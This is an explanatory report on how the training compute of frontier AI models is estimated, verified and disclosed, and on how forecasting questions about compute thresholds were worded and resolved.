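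None of this helps with runs that developers don't declare. For those, the options discussed in the study are requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, mapping large clusters from public information or satellite images, and protecting employees who report violations.

### Estimating operations from power measurements

A verifier could also attach instruments to the machines and estimate the operations without seeing the developer's code. A researcher tested this in 2026 on two small systems. The basic idea is that each operation uses a roughly constant amount of energy, so

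C ≈ (E − P × t) / e,

where E is the energy used above the idle level, P is the power that any job draws regardless of how much it calculates, t is the duration, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher found P and e by running programs whose operations were already known, then tested the formula on others.

The first system was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia graphics processor. The researcher trained 21 small transformers of different shapes on it, using random tokens, and included a measure of memory activity as well as power. The researcher then split the runs at random 200 times, each time using 14 runs to set the constants and the other 7 to measure the error. The mean error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10%.

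The second system had two linked V100s, an older chip that developers once used for serious training runs. The researcher ran 88 workloads on it, holding back a third for testing each time. Estimates based on power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network given all the measurements reduced it to 10.4%. The Jetson figure is a mean, so the comparison isn't exact, but the task seems to have been harder with two chips than with one.

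The researcher then wrote programs to fool the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. With an error that size, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 9.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks under time pressure, and a company with a large engineering team might find more effective attacks.

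For ordinary workloads these errors are within the Commission's 30% margin, which is impressive for a method that needs little more than a power meter. But the researcher set the constants using the same machine and the same kind of program as in the tests. A frontier run uses thousands of chips, with failures and restarts, and often several number formats. The V100 tests used only 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation takes less energy, so a verifier who assumed 16 bits would probably underestimate the compute of a run like DeepSeek-V3's.

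Power measurements also can't distinguish operations that count under the Commission's rule from other operations. If a developer recomputed all its activations, the chips would do a third more work than the rule counts, and the power measurements would include that extra work. The verifier has to install the instruments before training starts, so the method can't settle a dispute about an already trained model.

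## How is compute estimated when the developer does not disclose it?

The developers of the largest models rarely publish token counts or chip-hours, and nobody can measure a training run's power use after it has finished. Outsiders instead estimate compute from press reports, company claims and test scores, which give much rougher estimates than a well-documented paper.

### How disclosure has changed

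AI researchers have never routinely stated training compute. According to *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article written soon after GPT-4's release, none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS in 2021 gave it in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute but typically required only a description of the hardware and training setup. The article rejects hardware and training time as a substitute for a FLOP figure, but a reader who knows both can estimate that figure.

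Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. According to the report, US models use more compute than Chinese ones, but this can't be fully substantiated for recent years because US developers haven't directly reported their figures. The report takes its data on models from Epoch AI, so its charts aren't an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates.

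*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information they might disclose. Nine items concern compute, including the amount used in the final training run, the hardware and the energy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the team rewrote many items and added new companies. But the index covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI in both years, and their scores all fell, by 2 to 37 points.

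AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that training its model took 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure for its flagship model, though the company still had one of the three highest scores in the index.

The electricity and compute figures had allowed a rough check. If AI21 used H100s, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each including the server and cooling, the electricity would have been enough for 410,000 to 540,000 chip-hours. The reported compute would then imply 31–41% utilisation, which is plausible.

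Meta also became less open. Its Llama 3 paper gave enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the compute, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

### Second-hand reports

For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports that allowed it to estimate roughly which chips OpenAI used and for how long. The calculation is the ordinary hardware method. For example, 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 days at 35% utilisation would do

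25,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (312 × 10^12) × 0.35 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches Epoch AI's estimate. But so would 20,000 chips running for 112 days, and an outsider has no record to check either version against. Several news stories may also repeat one anonymous source, in which case their agreement adds nothing.

*Please Report Your Compute* estimated GPT-4's training compute at "up to 3e25 FLOP", about 1.4 times Epoch AI's current figure. The two estimates are fairly close, but neither comes from OpenAI.

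### Company claims and known clusters

Companies that don't publish a model's total training compute often publicize the size of a cluster or compare a new model with an old one. Estimates for xAI's models depend heavily on such statements. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP.

xAI said that it trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s and used roughly ten times as much compute as for Grok 2. If Grok 2 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the comparison gives 3 × 10^26 for Grok 3. The cluster gives almost the same answer, 3.1 × 10^26, if it ran for three months at 40% utilisation. But xAI's statements leave both of those numbers open. Two months at 30% would give 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and four months at 50% would give 5.1 × 10^26.

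A comparison with an older model carries over any error in the older model's estimate. The comparison may also be ambiguous, since "ten times the compute" could refer to pretraining, all of training or only the number of chips. Even when the meaning is clear, the multiplier is usually a round number. If Grok 2's figure is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the multiplier by a factor of 1.5, the estimate for Grok 3 is uncertain by a factor of about 3.2.

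Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute by starting from what it knew about Grok 3's training and making assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. The estimate was 246 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $490 million. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague" and warns of significant uncertainty.

The total of 246 million H100-hours looks low for Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the same model. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, those hours could produce at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 57%. That is above the usual 30–50%, and reinforcement learning normally lowers utilisation. At 40%, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could explain the difference, because 57% of the 16-bit peak is about 29% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI may also have based the two figures on different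 statements from xAI. Both the published estimate and the one calculated at 40% utilisation are well below 10^27 FLOP.

Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, vary by a similar amount. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian. He said no single cluster had enough compute, so the company trained across several, "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's training compute, GPT-4.5 took about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But he could have meant a tenfold gain that came partly from better methods.

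Compute can also be estimated from cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative cost of about $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 10^24 FLOP per million dollars, so $200 million would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But in a note to the same article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which would bring the estimate closer to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

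Prices are an even weaker clue. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input tokens with GPT-4.5 as with GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output tokens. This suggests that GPT-4.5 used many more parameters per token, but prices also depend on demand and profit, and they give no information about how many tokens the model was trained on.

### Reading compute off test scores

When a company discloses almost nothing about how it trained a model, the model's scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, may be the best remaining evidence of its training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI estimates how much compute a model would normally need to reach a given score.

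It first collects many benchmarks and many models whose compute and scores are both known. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that predicts the score from the compute. The curve is a sigmoid, a flattened S. Weak models score little better than chance, scores rise through the middle of the range, and they level off as models approach full marks. One common form is

S = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

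where S is the score, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, L is the score from guessing, U is the highest possible score, m is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness. Solving for x gives the compute for a given score:

x = m + (1/k) × ln((S − L) / (U − S)).

Epoch AI then applies the fitted curves to the model whose compute is unknown. It checks that the estimates remain reasonable when it leaves out some of the scores. Finally, it combines the estimates with whatever else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

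Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the highest possible score is 100%. If the curve's midpoint is 10^24 FLOP and its steepness is 1.5, it gives the following results.

| Score | Compute from the curve (FLOP) | If the score were 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24, or 19% more |
| 85% | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25, or 31% more |
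| 96% | 8.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26, or 3 times as much |

A different prompt or a few badly written questions can easily shift a score by two percentage points. That shift hardly matters in the middle of the curve, but near the top it changes the compute estimate threefold. The leading models of 2026 score near the top of many older tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, all six models in the results table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

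Different benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. In OpenAI's table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond (95.3% to 93.7%), but much lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line (19.1% to 52.6%). An estimate based only on GPQA Diamond would assign Gemini more training compute than Claude, while one based only on Terminal-Bench would assign it much less. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to reduce the effect of any one.

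A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by comparing models with similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Reasoning methods, which spread from September 2024, made the problem much worse. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train performs as well as an older one that cost $200 million and $2 million. A curve fitted to older models would therefore overestimate the new model's compute about ninefold. Dividing every estimate by ten wouldn't solve the problem, because Epoch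 AI says the tenfold reduction is a rough figure from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

The decline in disclosure also makes these curves harder to update. Fitting a curve for the newest methods requires recent models with known compute, but frontier companies have stopped publishing compute figures. The recent models that still have published figures come mostly from more open developers, whose methods may differ from those used at the frontier.

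Researchers also can't use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates were inferred from those scores. Points inferred from a curve fall close to it by construction, so including them would make the relationship look tighter than it is. Epoch AI recommends excluding them, and users can filter them out with the estimation method field in its database.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

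Estimators also can't safely assume that a company's newer and better model took more compute than its last one. OpenAI's training compute did rise through several generations of GPT, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-4.5 had very likely used more than GPT-5, which came out about six months later and outperformed it on many useful tasks.

Epoch AI first points to the cost of improving each stage. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For the older model in the illustration above, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million. OpenAI therefore had good reason to spend on post-training first.

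Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because post-training at that scale would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data than the company had time for. Each experiment takes longer on a larger model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster".

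The argument is persuasive, but it is an inference from incentives and rough estimates, since OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, including experiments, because OpenAI's estimated spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5, a rule that also counts the compute for generating that data could narrow the gap further or reverse it.

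GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. A forecaster who expects a model to set a capability record shouldn't assume it will also set one for compute.

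### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because once post-training made up a large part of the total, scaling it further would add much more compute. This seems to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as its largest training run so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at the company's Stargate site in Texas.

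OpenAI's launch post gives dozens of test scores for Astra but no parameter count, token count, training hardware or FLOP figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as his company's Grace Blackwell system. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes him but at one point describes the figure as 100,000 "server racks". Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so a reader who took the phrase literally would overestimate the number of GPUs 72-fold. The article's headline and a remark it quotes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, refer to GPUs.

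These details allow a rough calculation. If each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would run at 10^20 FLOP/s and reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. Two months at 30% would give only 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and four months at 50% would give 1.3 × 10^27. The public statements are therefore consistent with Astra's training compute being below Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP or above the 10^27 FLOP in the RAND question.

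The true figure could fall outside this range. OpenAI said "more than" 100,000 chips, and it may not have used all of them throughout training. Reinforcement learning could have lowered the average utilisation, and 8-bit arithmetic could have raised the peak speed. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and whether their compute counts towards the total depends on the accounting rule.

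A developer's total computing capacity can set an upper limit, because a training run can't use more compute than all the developer's chips could supply in that time. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the capacity available to five leading AI developers and of how they divide it between research, training and serving customers. Most of that capacity goes to other work, so the limit will usually be far above the true figure.

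Anthropic's upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models is more informative to outsiders than a cluster size would be, because it refers directly to training compute. But its largest models are the most likely exceptions, so a model such as Claude Opus 5 could be above or below the limit.

### Blanks and revisions in the database

Epoch AI leaves the compute field empty when it has too little evidence for an estimate. Its database had compute figures for 44 of its 70 notable base models from 2023. Epoch AI argues that the gaps have a relatively small effect on its projections of how many models will pass a threshold, because the number of models with known compute has grown by 18% a year, while the total has grown by 12%. If both trends continue, 61 of 88 notable base models would have a compute figure in 2025, and 140 of 155 in 2030.

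That argument doesn't apply to the largest training run, because the record depends on a single model. If the true record holder is one of the models with no compute estimate, the database will show the wrong record even if every figure in it is correct. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest "known" training run, which allows for a larger one that nobody outside its developer could estimate.

Published estimates can also change, and it can be hard to find out when. The three entries in Epoch AI's changelog, from June 2024 to July 2025, describe changes to the documentation and the layout of the data, but none gives both an old and a new compute figure for a model. Anyone who wants to know which estimate the database listed for a model on a particular date may therefore need a saved copy.

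Counts of notable models can differ even for a past year. The Stanford HAI report, which uses a copy of Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026, counts 50 notable US models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. Stanford HAI's web page *Research and Development* gives 59 and 35. The page may use a later copy with more models, since Epoch AI keeps adding them, including old ones.

Revisions are easier to trace when the estimator explains them in public. Vladimir Nesov did this when he lowered his guess for some Opus 4 models from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to below 10^26 because of Anthropic's limit.

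### What companies tell the EU

Regulators can get figures that the public never sees. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can also request the compute figure that companies record under the Code of Practice.

Very little of this becomes public. The Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, and the summary that companies must publish covers their training data, not their compute. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't have to give their compute. A listed model may not have passed 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers equally capable. The AI Office could therefore hold a precise compute figure for a model while forecasters have to guess it from the size of a cluster.

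## How have questions on training compute been worded and resolved?

Forecasting platforms have no access to the AI Office's files, so they resolve questions on training compute using public information. Since 2018, two early questions have resolved No, one has resolved Ambiguous, and Metaculus has annulled another. The platform that ran the question on 10^27 FLOP shut down about ten months before the question's deadline.

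### What forecasters had to define in 2019

In 2019, forecasters held an online workshop about three Metaculus questions on growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. The questions were whether, by 2024, there would be a two-year period in which the record grew less than twofold, eightfold or 32-fold. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, it would grow about 130-fold in two years, so growth of less than 32-fold would have been a marked slowdown.

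The participants tested the wording by imagining a clairvoyant who could see the future. If she would still have to ask what the question meant, it was unclear. She would have had several things to ask:

- **Which date counts?** OpenAI had trained its Dota 2 program for ten months, so the end of training and the publication of a paper could fall in different periods. The organisers chose the first public announcement.
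- **What is "compute"?** It could have meant money or operations. They chose operations used to train one particular system, without the search for good settings or a good design.
- **Does precision matter?** A switch to 8-bit training could raise the record without any larger cluster. They decided to count every operation equally.

The last answer came from OpenAI's own method, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. OpenAI counted additions and multiplications separately, ignored numerical precision, and tried to estimate the operations the chips actually performed instead of assuming they ran at peak speed.

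One participant raised a problem that no definition could solve. Suppose one experiment used 1 FLOP, a second used 1.01, and a third may have used 1,000, but its authors "don't say exactly". The organisers replied that sometimes a rough estimate would be enough, sometimes the question might resolve as ambiguous, and sometimes everyone would have to wait for more information. All three are sensible, but a forecaster couldn't know in advance which would apply, and an administrator could choose after seeing which answer the rough estimate supported.

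The same year, the company Parallel tried to spare question writers from repeating this work. Its *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) introduced a public dictionary of definitions. A writer would tag a question with the dictionary's version number, so later improvements wouldn't change the meaning of older questions.

For training compute, Parallel adopted OpenAI's method and assumed a utilisation of about 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. It excluded the compute used to search for settings and designs, and the total for all the experiments in a paper. With a fixed utilisation, two people who start from the same chip-hours will calculate the same total, but that total can be well off. Reflection AI's Beam averaged 18% over its executed steps, so an estimate that assumed 33% would have been nearly twice as high as one that used the measured rate.

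### Avogadro's number of operations

Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) set a threshold of about 6.02 × 10^23 operations, to be reached by the end of 2019. Forecasting ran from 17 January to 15 March 2019, and the combined forecast of the 68 participants was 70%. Metaculus resolved the question No on 1 February 2020. The 70% forecast therefore had a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

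Metaculus had already asked the same question about the end of 2018. The 141 forecasters gave it 40%, and it also resolved No.

The forecasters had a specific reason to be more confident about 2019. In January, DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, and some forecasters thought its training had already passed the threshold. In petaFLOP/s-days, Avogadro's number is

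(6.02 × 10^23) / (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 6,970.

A commenter on Metaculus cited an estimate of 28,000 petaFLOP/s-days for AlphaStar, four times the threshold. Someone at the workshop gave a range of "10-25", apparently in thousands of petaFLOP/s-days, since the same list had 1.8 for DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero. Without the thousands, the low end of the range would be less than 1/600 of the threshold.

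It isn't clear why AlphaStar did not lead to a Yes. Metaculus may have accepted a lower estimate, or it may have found no figure good enough. The bottom of the workshop range, 10,000, is only 1.4 times the threshold, so a modest error in the assumed utilisation could have changed the answer. The unit conversion also matters a little, since OpenAI rounded a petaFLOP/s-day to 10^20 operations, which would make the threshold 6,020.

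In a later series, which opened in 2021, Metaculus put the training compute record as of one date at 13,500 petaFLOP/s-days. The record covers every earlier model, so by then Metaculus can't have accepted an estimate of 28,000 for AlphaStar, or anything in the upper part of the workshop range. It could still have accepted an estimate of 10,000, although that would have meant a Yes on the Avogadro question.

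AlphaStar's figure also affected the questions about growth. AlphaGo Zero's 1,800 petaFLOP/s-days dated from late 2017. If no run passed 6,970 by the end of 2019, the record grew less than fourfold in about two years, and that period alone would have settled the eightfold question. At 25,000 for AlphaStar, the record would have grown 14-fold. Several questions that look independent can therefore depend on the same uncertain estimate.

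### Predicting one person's prediction

In June 2020, Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) gave people eight days to predict what someone named Buck would, once informed, predict for the largest machine learning run before 2030. Buck could give his answer within weeks, so the question didn't require a ten-year wait.

The median of 23 forecasters was 12.3, with half of the probability between about 9 and 16. The published forecast shows no unit. If 12.3 is a power of ten in petaFLOP/s-days, it equals 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP, more than 300,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If it is a plain number of petaFLOP/s-days, it equals 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, less than AlphaGo Zero used. The first reading is much more plausible for a forecast about 2030, but the published forecast should state the unit.

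The question was due to resolve on 26 July 2020, and it resolved Ambiguous. Metaculus doesn't give a reason with the result. Buck may not have produced a forecast, or his forecast may not have translated into a single number. A question of this kind depends on one person to supply the answer.

### A series of records

In January 2021, Metaculus opened a series of questions on the largest amount of compute "ever used in training an AI experiment" by several dates. Forecasting closed in March 2025, though the final resolution isn't due until the end of 2030. Metaculus shows three results, which convert as follows.

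| Displayed result (petaFLOP/s-days) | In FLOP |
|---|---|
| 13,500 | 1.17 × 10^24 |
| 31,700 | 2.74 × 10^24 |
| 321,000 | 2.77 × 10^25 |

For the smallest result, the Metaculus crowd median was 16,980 petaFLOP/s-days, with half the probability between 7,718 and 37,330. The result was about 20% below the median, so the forecast was good for a quantity that had been growing so fast.

The results don't name a model or a source, so nobody can check them directly. The largest result is probably an estimate for GPT-4 or a model of similar size. It is a third higher than Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and slightly lower than the "up to 3e25" in *Please Report Your Compute*. Metaculus may have used an older estimate for GPT-4 or a current one for another model.

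A difference of a third would not change the answer to many yes-or-no questions. For example, 2.1 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP are both above 10^25. But when a question asks for a number, the platform scores each forecast by how much probability it gave to values near the result, so changing the estimate by a third changes every score.

The forecasts for an unresolved date, apparently the last, covered a very wide range. The median was 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 6.1 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

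Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) added the word "estimated" so the administrators don't have to claim they know the true record. The wording doesn't specify whose estimate counts if two organisations disagree. The question is scheduled to resolve in April 2124, when the organisations that estimate compute today may no longer exist.

### A judgement that the government never made

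On 20 January 2025, Metaculus annulled a question on whether the US government would deem that a developer had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Its 31 forecasters had put the probability at 90%.

On the same day, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold and the date both fit, so the revocation very likely explains the annulment, although Metaculus doesn't give this reason with the result.

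The event the question was meant to track seems to have happened almost immediately afterwards, with the release of Grok 3 in February 2025. A question about the training run itself, settled by Epoch AI's estimates, would have resolved Yes. The writer instead chose the government as the judge, which was reasonable while developers had to report to it, because the government would have had figures that Epoch AI lacked.

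Metaculus could also have left the question open and resolved it No if the government made no such finding by the end of 2025. A forecast of 90% would then have received a Brier score of 0.81. Because Metaculus annulled the question, forecasters avoided a heavy penalty for a change of policy, but those who had allowed for such a change received no credit.

The possibility of annulment changes what a forecast means. An annulled question gives no score, so a forecaster does best by ignoring that outcome and dividing the remaining probability between Yes and No:

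p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 54% chance of Yes, a 6% chance of No and a 40% chance of annulment. Their best forecast is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. A policymaker who read that as the chance that the government would recognise such a model would be badly misled, even though the forecaster had done nothing wrong.

### The 10^27 FLOP question, clause by clause

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question with much fuller criteria than the Metaculus questions appear to have had. Its criteria address several of the failures above, and most of the remaining gaps appear only when two clauses are read together.

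The criteria require that a model "has been trained using at least" 10^27 FLOP. Any kind of model qualifies, whether it produces text, images or biological predictions. The criteria don't specify which computation counts toward the total. When the question is resolved on Epoch AI's figure, Epoch AI's counting rule applies by default. But a developer that also counted the compute used for synthetic data and discarded runs could announce 10^27 FLOP for a model that Epoch AI would estimate at 5 × 10^26, and the question would resolve Yes.

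The Initiative accepts "direct statements by the developers on the amount of training compute" and gives them precedence over outside estimates. Many public statements wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's rough number of chips for GPT-6 Astra isn't an amount of compute, and Anthropic's limit applies to "most" of its 2026 models, so it can't show that any particular model was within it.

If the developer gives no figure, the administrators wait for an estimate from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates, they consult experts or other research organisations. The criteria don't cover the case where Epoch AI still provides estimates but has none for a particular model. Read strictly, they would require the administrators to wait indefinitely for that estimate without consulting anyone else.

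Epoch AI's confidence labels do not affect the resolution. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP marked Speculative would be enough for a Yes, although its 90% interval would run from 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^28. Ignoring the labels makes the question easier to settle, because otherwise the least documented models could never count, but it also means that the answer may depend on which middle value an analyst chose.

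A model must have a publication date of 31 May 2027 or earlier in Epoch AI's data, but the compute estimate can come later. If it does, the administrators resolve the question as of the publication date and don't score forecasts made after that date. Otherwise, forecasters could score well by raising their forecasts to 99% after an obviously huge model was released but before Epoch AI finished its estimate.

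The criteria include instructions for filtering Epoch AI's table by country. For US models, the country must be "exactly" the United States, and for the others, the list of countries must not include the United States. A model developed jointly by an American and a British organisation would pass neither filter. This could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American owner, if Epoch AI listed both countries for its models. Because the filters are instructions for finding models, the administrators would probably have used their judgement, but the criteria don't specify how.

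The Initiative voids the question if later information shows that a model published before it opened had already reached 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 came out two months before the question opened, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at half the threshold. The clause would apply if xAI disclosed a figure twice as high or Epoch AI doubled its estimate. Because the clause voids the whole question, forecasts about models from outside the United States would also be voided.

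The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd forecast for a US organisation rose from 76% at the start of December 2025 to 85% in mid-January. By about 27 January 2026, it was 86%, and the forecast for an organisation elsewhere was 56%. The 56% looks high, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest Chinese models with published figures, took about 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, a hundredth of the threshold. A non-US developer would have had to train on a far larger scale within 16 months and then either publish the total or reveal enough for Epoch AI to estimate it.

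These forecasts are no longer live. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website, the programme has concluded and the site is now a permanent archive. It closed in the summer of 2026. The administrators were resolving questions as late as 27 July, when they resolved *What will the global average temperature anomaly for June 2026 be* (2026). It isn't clear what they did with the 10^27 question, which had about ten months left.

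The criteria included a plan for losing Epoch AI but not for losing the platform, which is what happened. Epoch AI was still updating its database in late November 2026, so readers can probably work out how the question would have resolved by applying the criteria themselves in June 2027. There will be no official answer to check their result against and no scores.

### Markets that resolve on reports and polls

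On Manifold, users bet play money on questions written by other users, and the person who wrote a question usually decides how it resolves. The criteria vary more than on the other platforms, and some rely on sources other than Epoch AI.

Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* resolves on credible reporting before 2027. The source can be a recognised news outlet, a government report or an academic paper. It must state that the run took place in China and include "a clear and valid calculation" of the compute. If credible sources disagree, the market follows their consensus, or resolves as ambiguous if there is none. In April 2026 the market price implied a 71% chance.

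These conditions make a Yes much harder to reach than the title suggests. A Chinese company could train the model in Malaysia or Singapore, where the run wouldn't count. It could also train in China and publish nothing, and even a well-informed newspaper might report the total without showing the calculation. For reasons like these, one trader, apparently a program, bet on No when the price was 86%, but still put the probability of a Yes at about 68%. If the chance of such a run was 80% and the chance of a qualifying report following it was 50%, the probability of a Yes would be only 40%, unless a false report was likely.

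Resolving Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model* involves two uncertain steps. The market's creator has to decide which model first reached ASL-3, a level on the scale Anthropic uses to match its safety precautions to a model's risks, and then needs a credible report of that model's training compute. In November 2025 the creator chose Claude Opus 4.5, after remarking that Anthropic's documents were confusing on this point, but resolution still had to wait for a compute figure.

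If people disagree about whether a report is credible, the creator can hold a one-week poll. A poll always produces an answer, but the voters may have bet on the outcome, and they have no more access to Anthropic's records than anyone else. For disagreements about the calculation, the criteria refer to Epoch AI's latest method. This is a better safeguard because people can check whether someone has followed the method.

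Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 wouldn't settle this market, because it covers only models released in 2026 and Opus 4.5 came out in 2025. Vladimir Nesov's earlier and later guesses for the Opus 4 models would lead to different answers, and a market that had paid out on the earlier guess couldn't easily have taken the money back.

A claim can remain in doubt for months after its deadline. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* tracks claims from the AI 2027 scenario, including that there would be a public model of 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025. In March 2026, almost three months after that date, traders still gave the claim a 28% chance, perhaps partly because evidence could arrive late. People also disagreed about models that were already out. In one online discussion, a commenter cited an estimate of 4–6 × 10^27 FLOP for Grok 4, while a reply calculated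 about 3 × 10^26 for pretraining and perhaps 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The first estimate would have made the claim true, but the reply's total of roughly 4 × 10^26 is less than half the required compute.

A question's list of answers can have gaps. Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model* was about models with freely available weights on 1 July 2025. Its answers included ranges from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27, but apparently none from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The displayed probabilities add up to about 99%, so that range seems to have been missing rather than hidden. The title also doesn't define "best".

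A more careful Manifold market for the end of 2026 lists Epoch AI's data, company statements and peer-reviewed papers as its sources. Its creator promises not to bet on it, which removes one reason to distrust the resolution. The creator will still need a rule for choosing among the three sources if they disagree.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the main questions by the weakness that mattered most. Where a platform gave no reason for an outcome, the classification is an inference.

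| Failure | Question | Outcome | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined quantity | Growth of the record over two years, by 2024 | Organisers clarified the terms at a workshop | The wording left the date, the precision and the operations to count unclear |
| Undefined quantity | Compute of the best open-weight model, July 2025 | Not known | "Best" had no definition, and one range of answers was missing |
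| No source | Buck's prediction for 2030 | Ambiguous | Only one person could supply the answer |
| No source | Record compute by several dates | Three results, from 13,500 to 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days | The results name no model or estimate |
| No source | Compute of the first ASL-3 model | Waiting for a credible report | The developer hasn't published a figure |
| Source withdrawn | US government finding on 10^26 FLOP | Annulled | The reporting rule behind the question disappeared |
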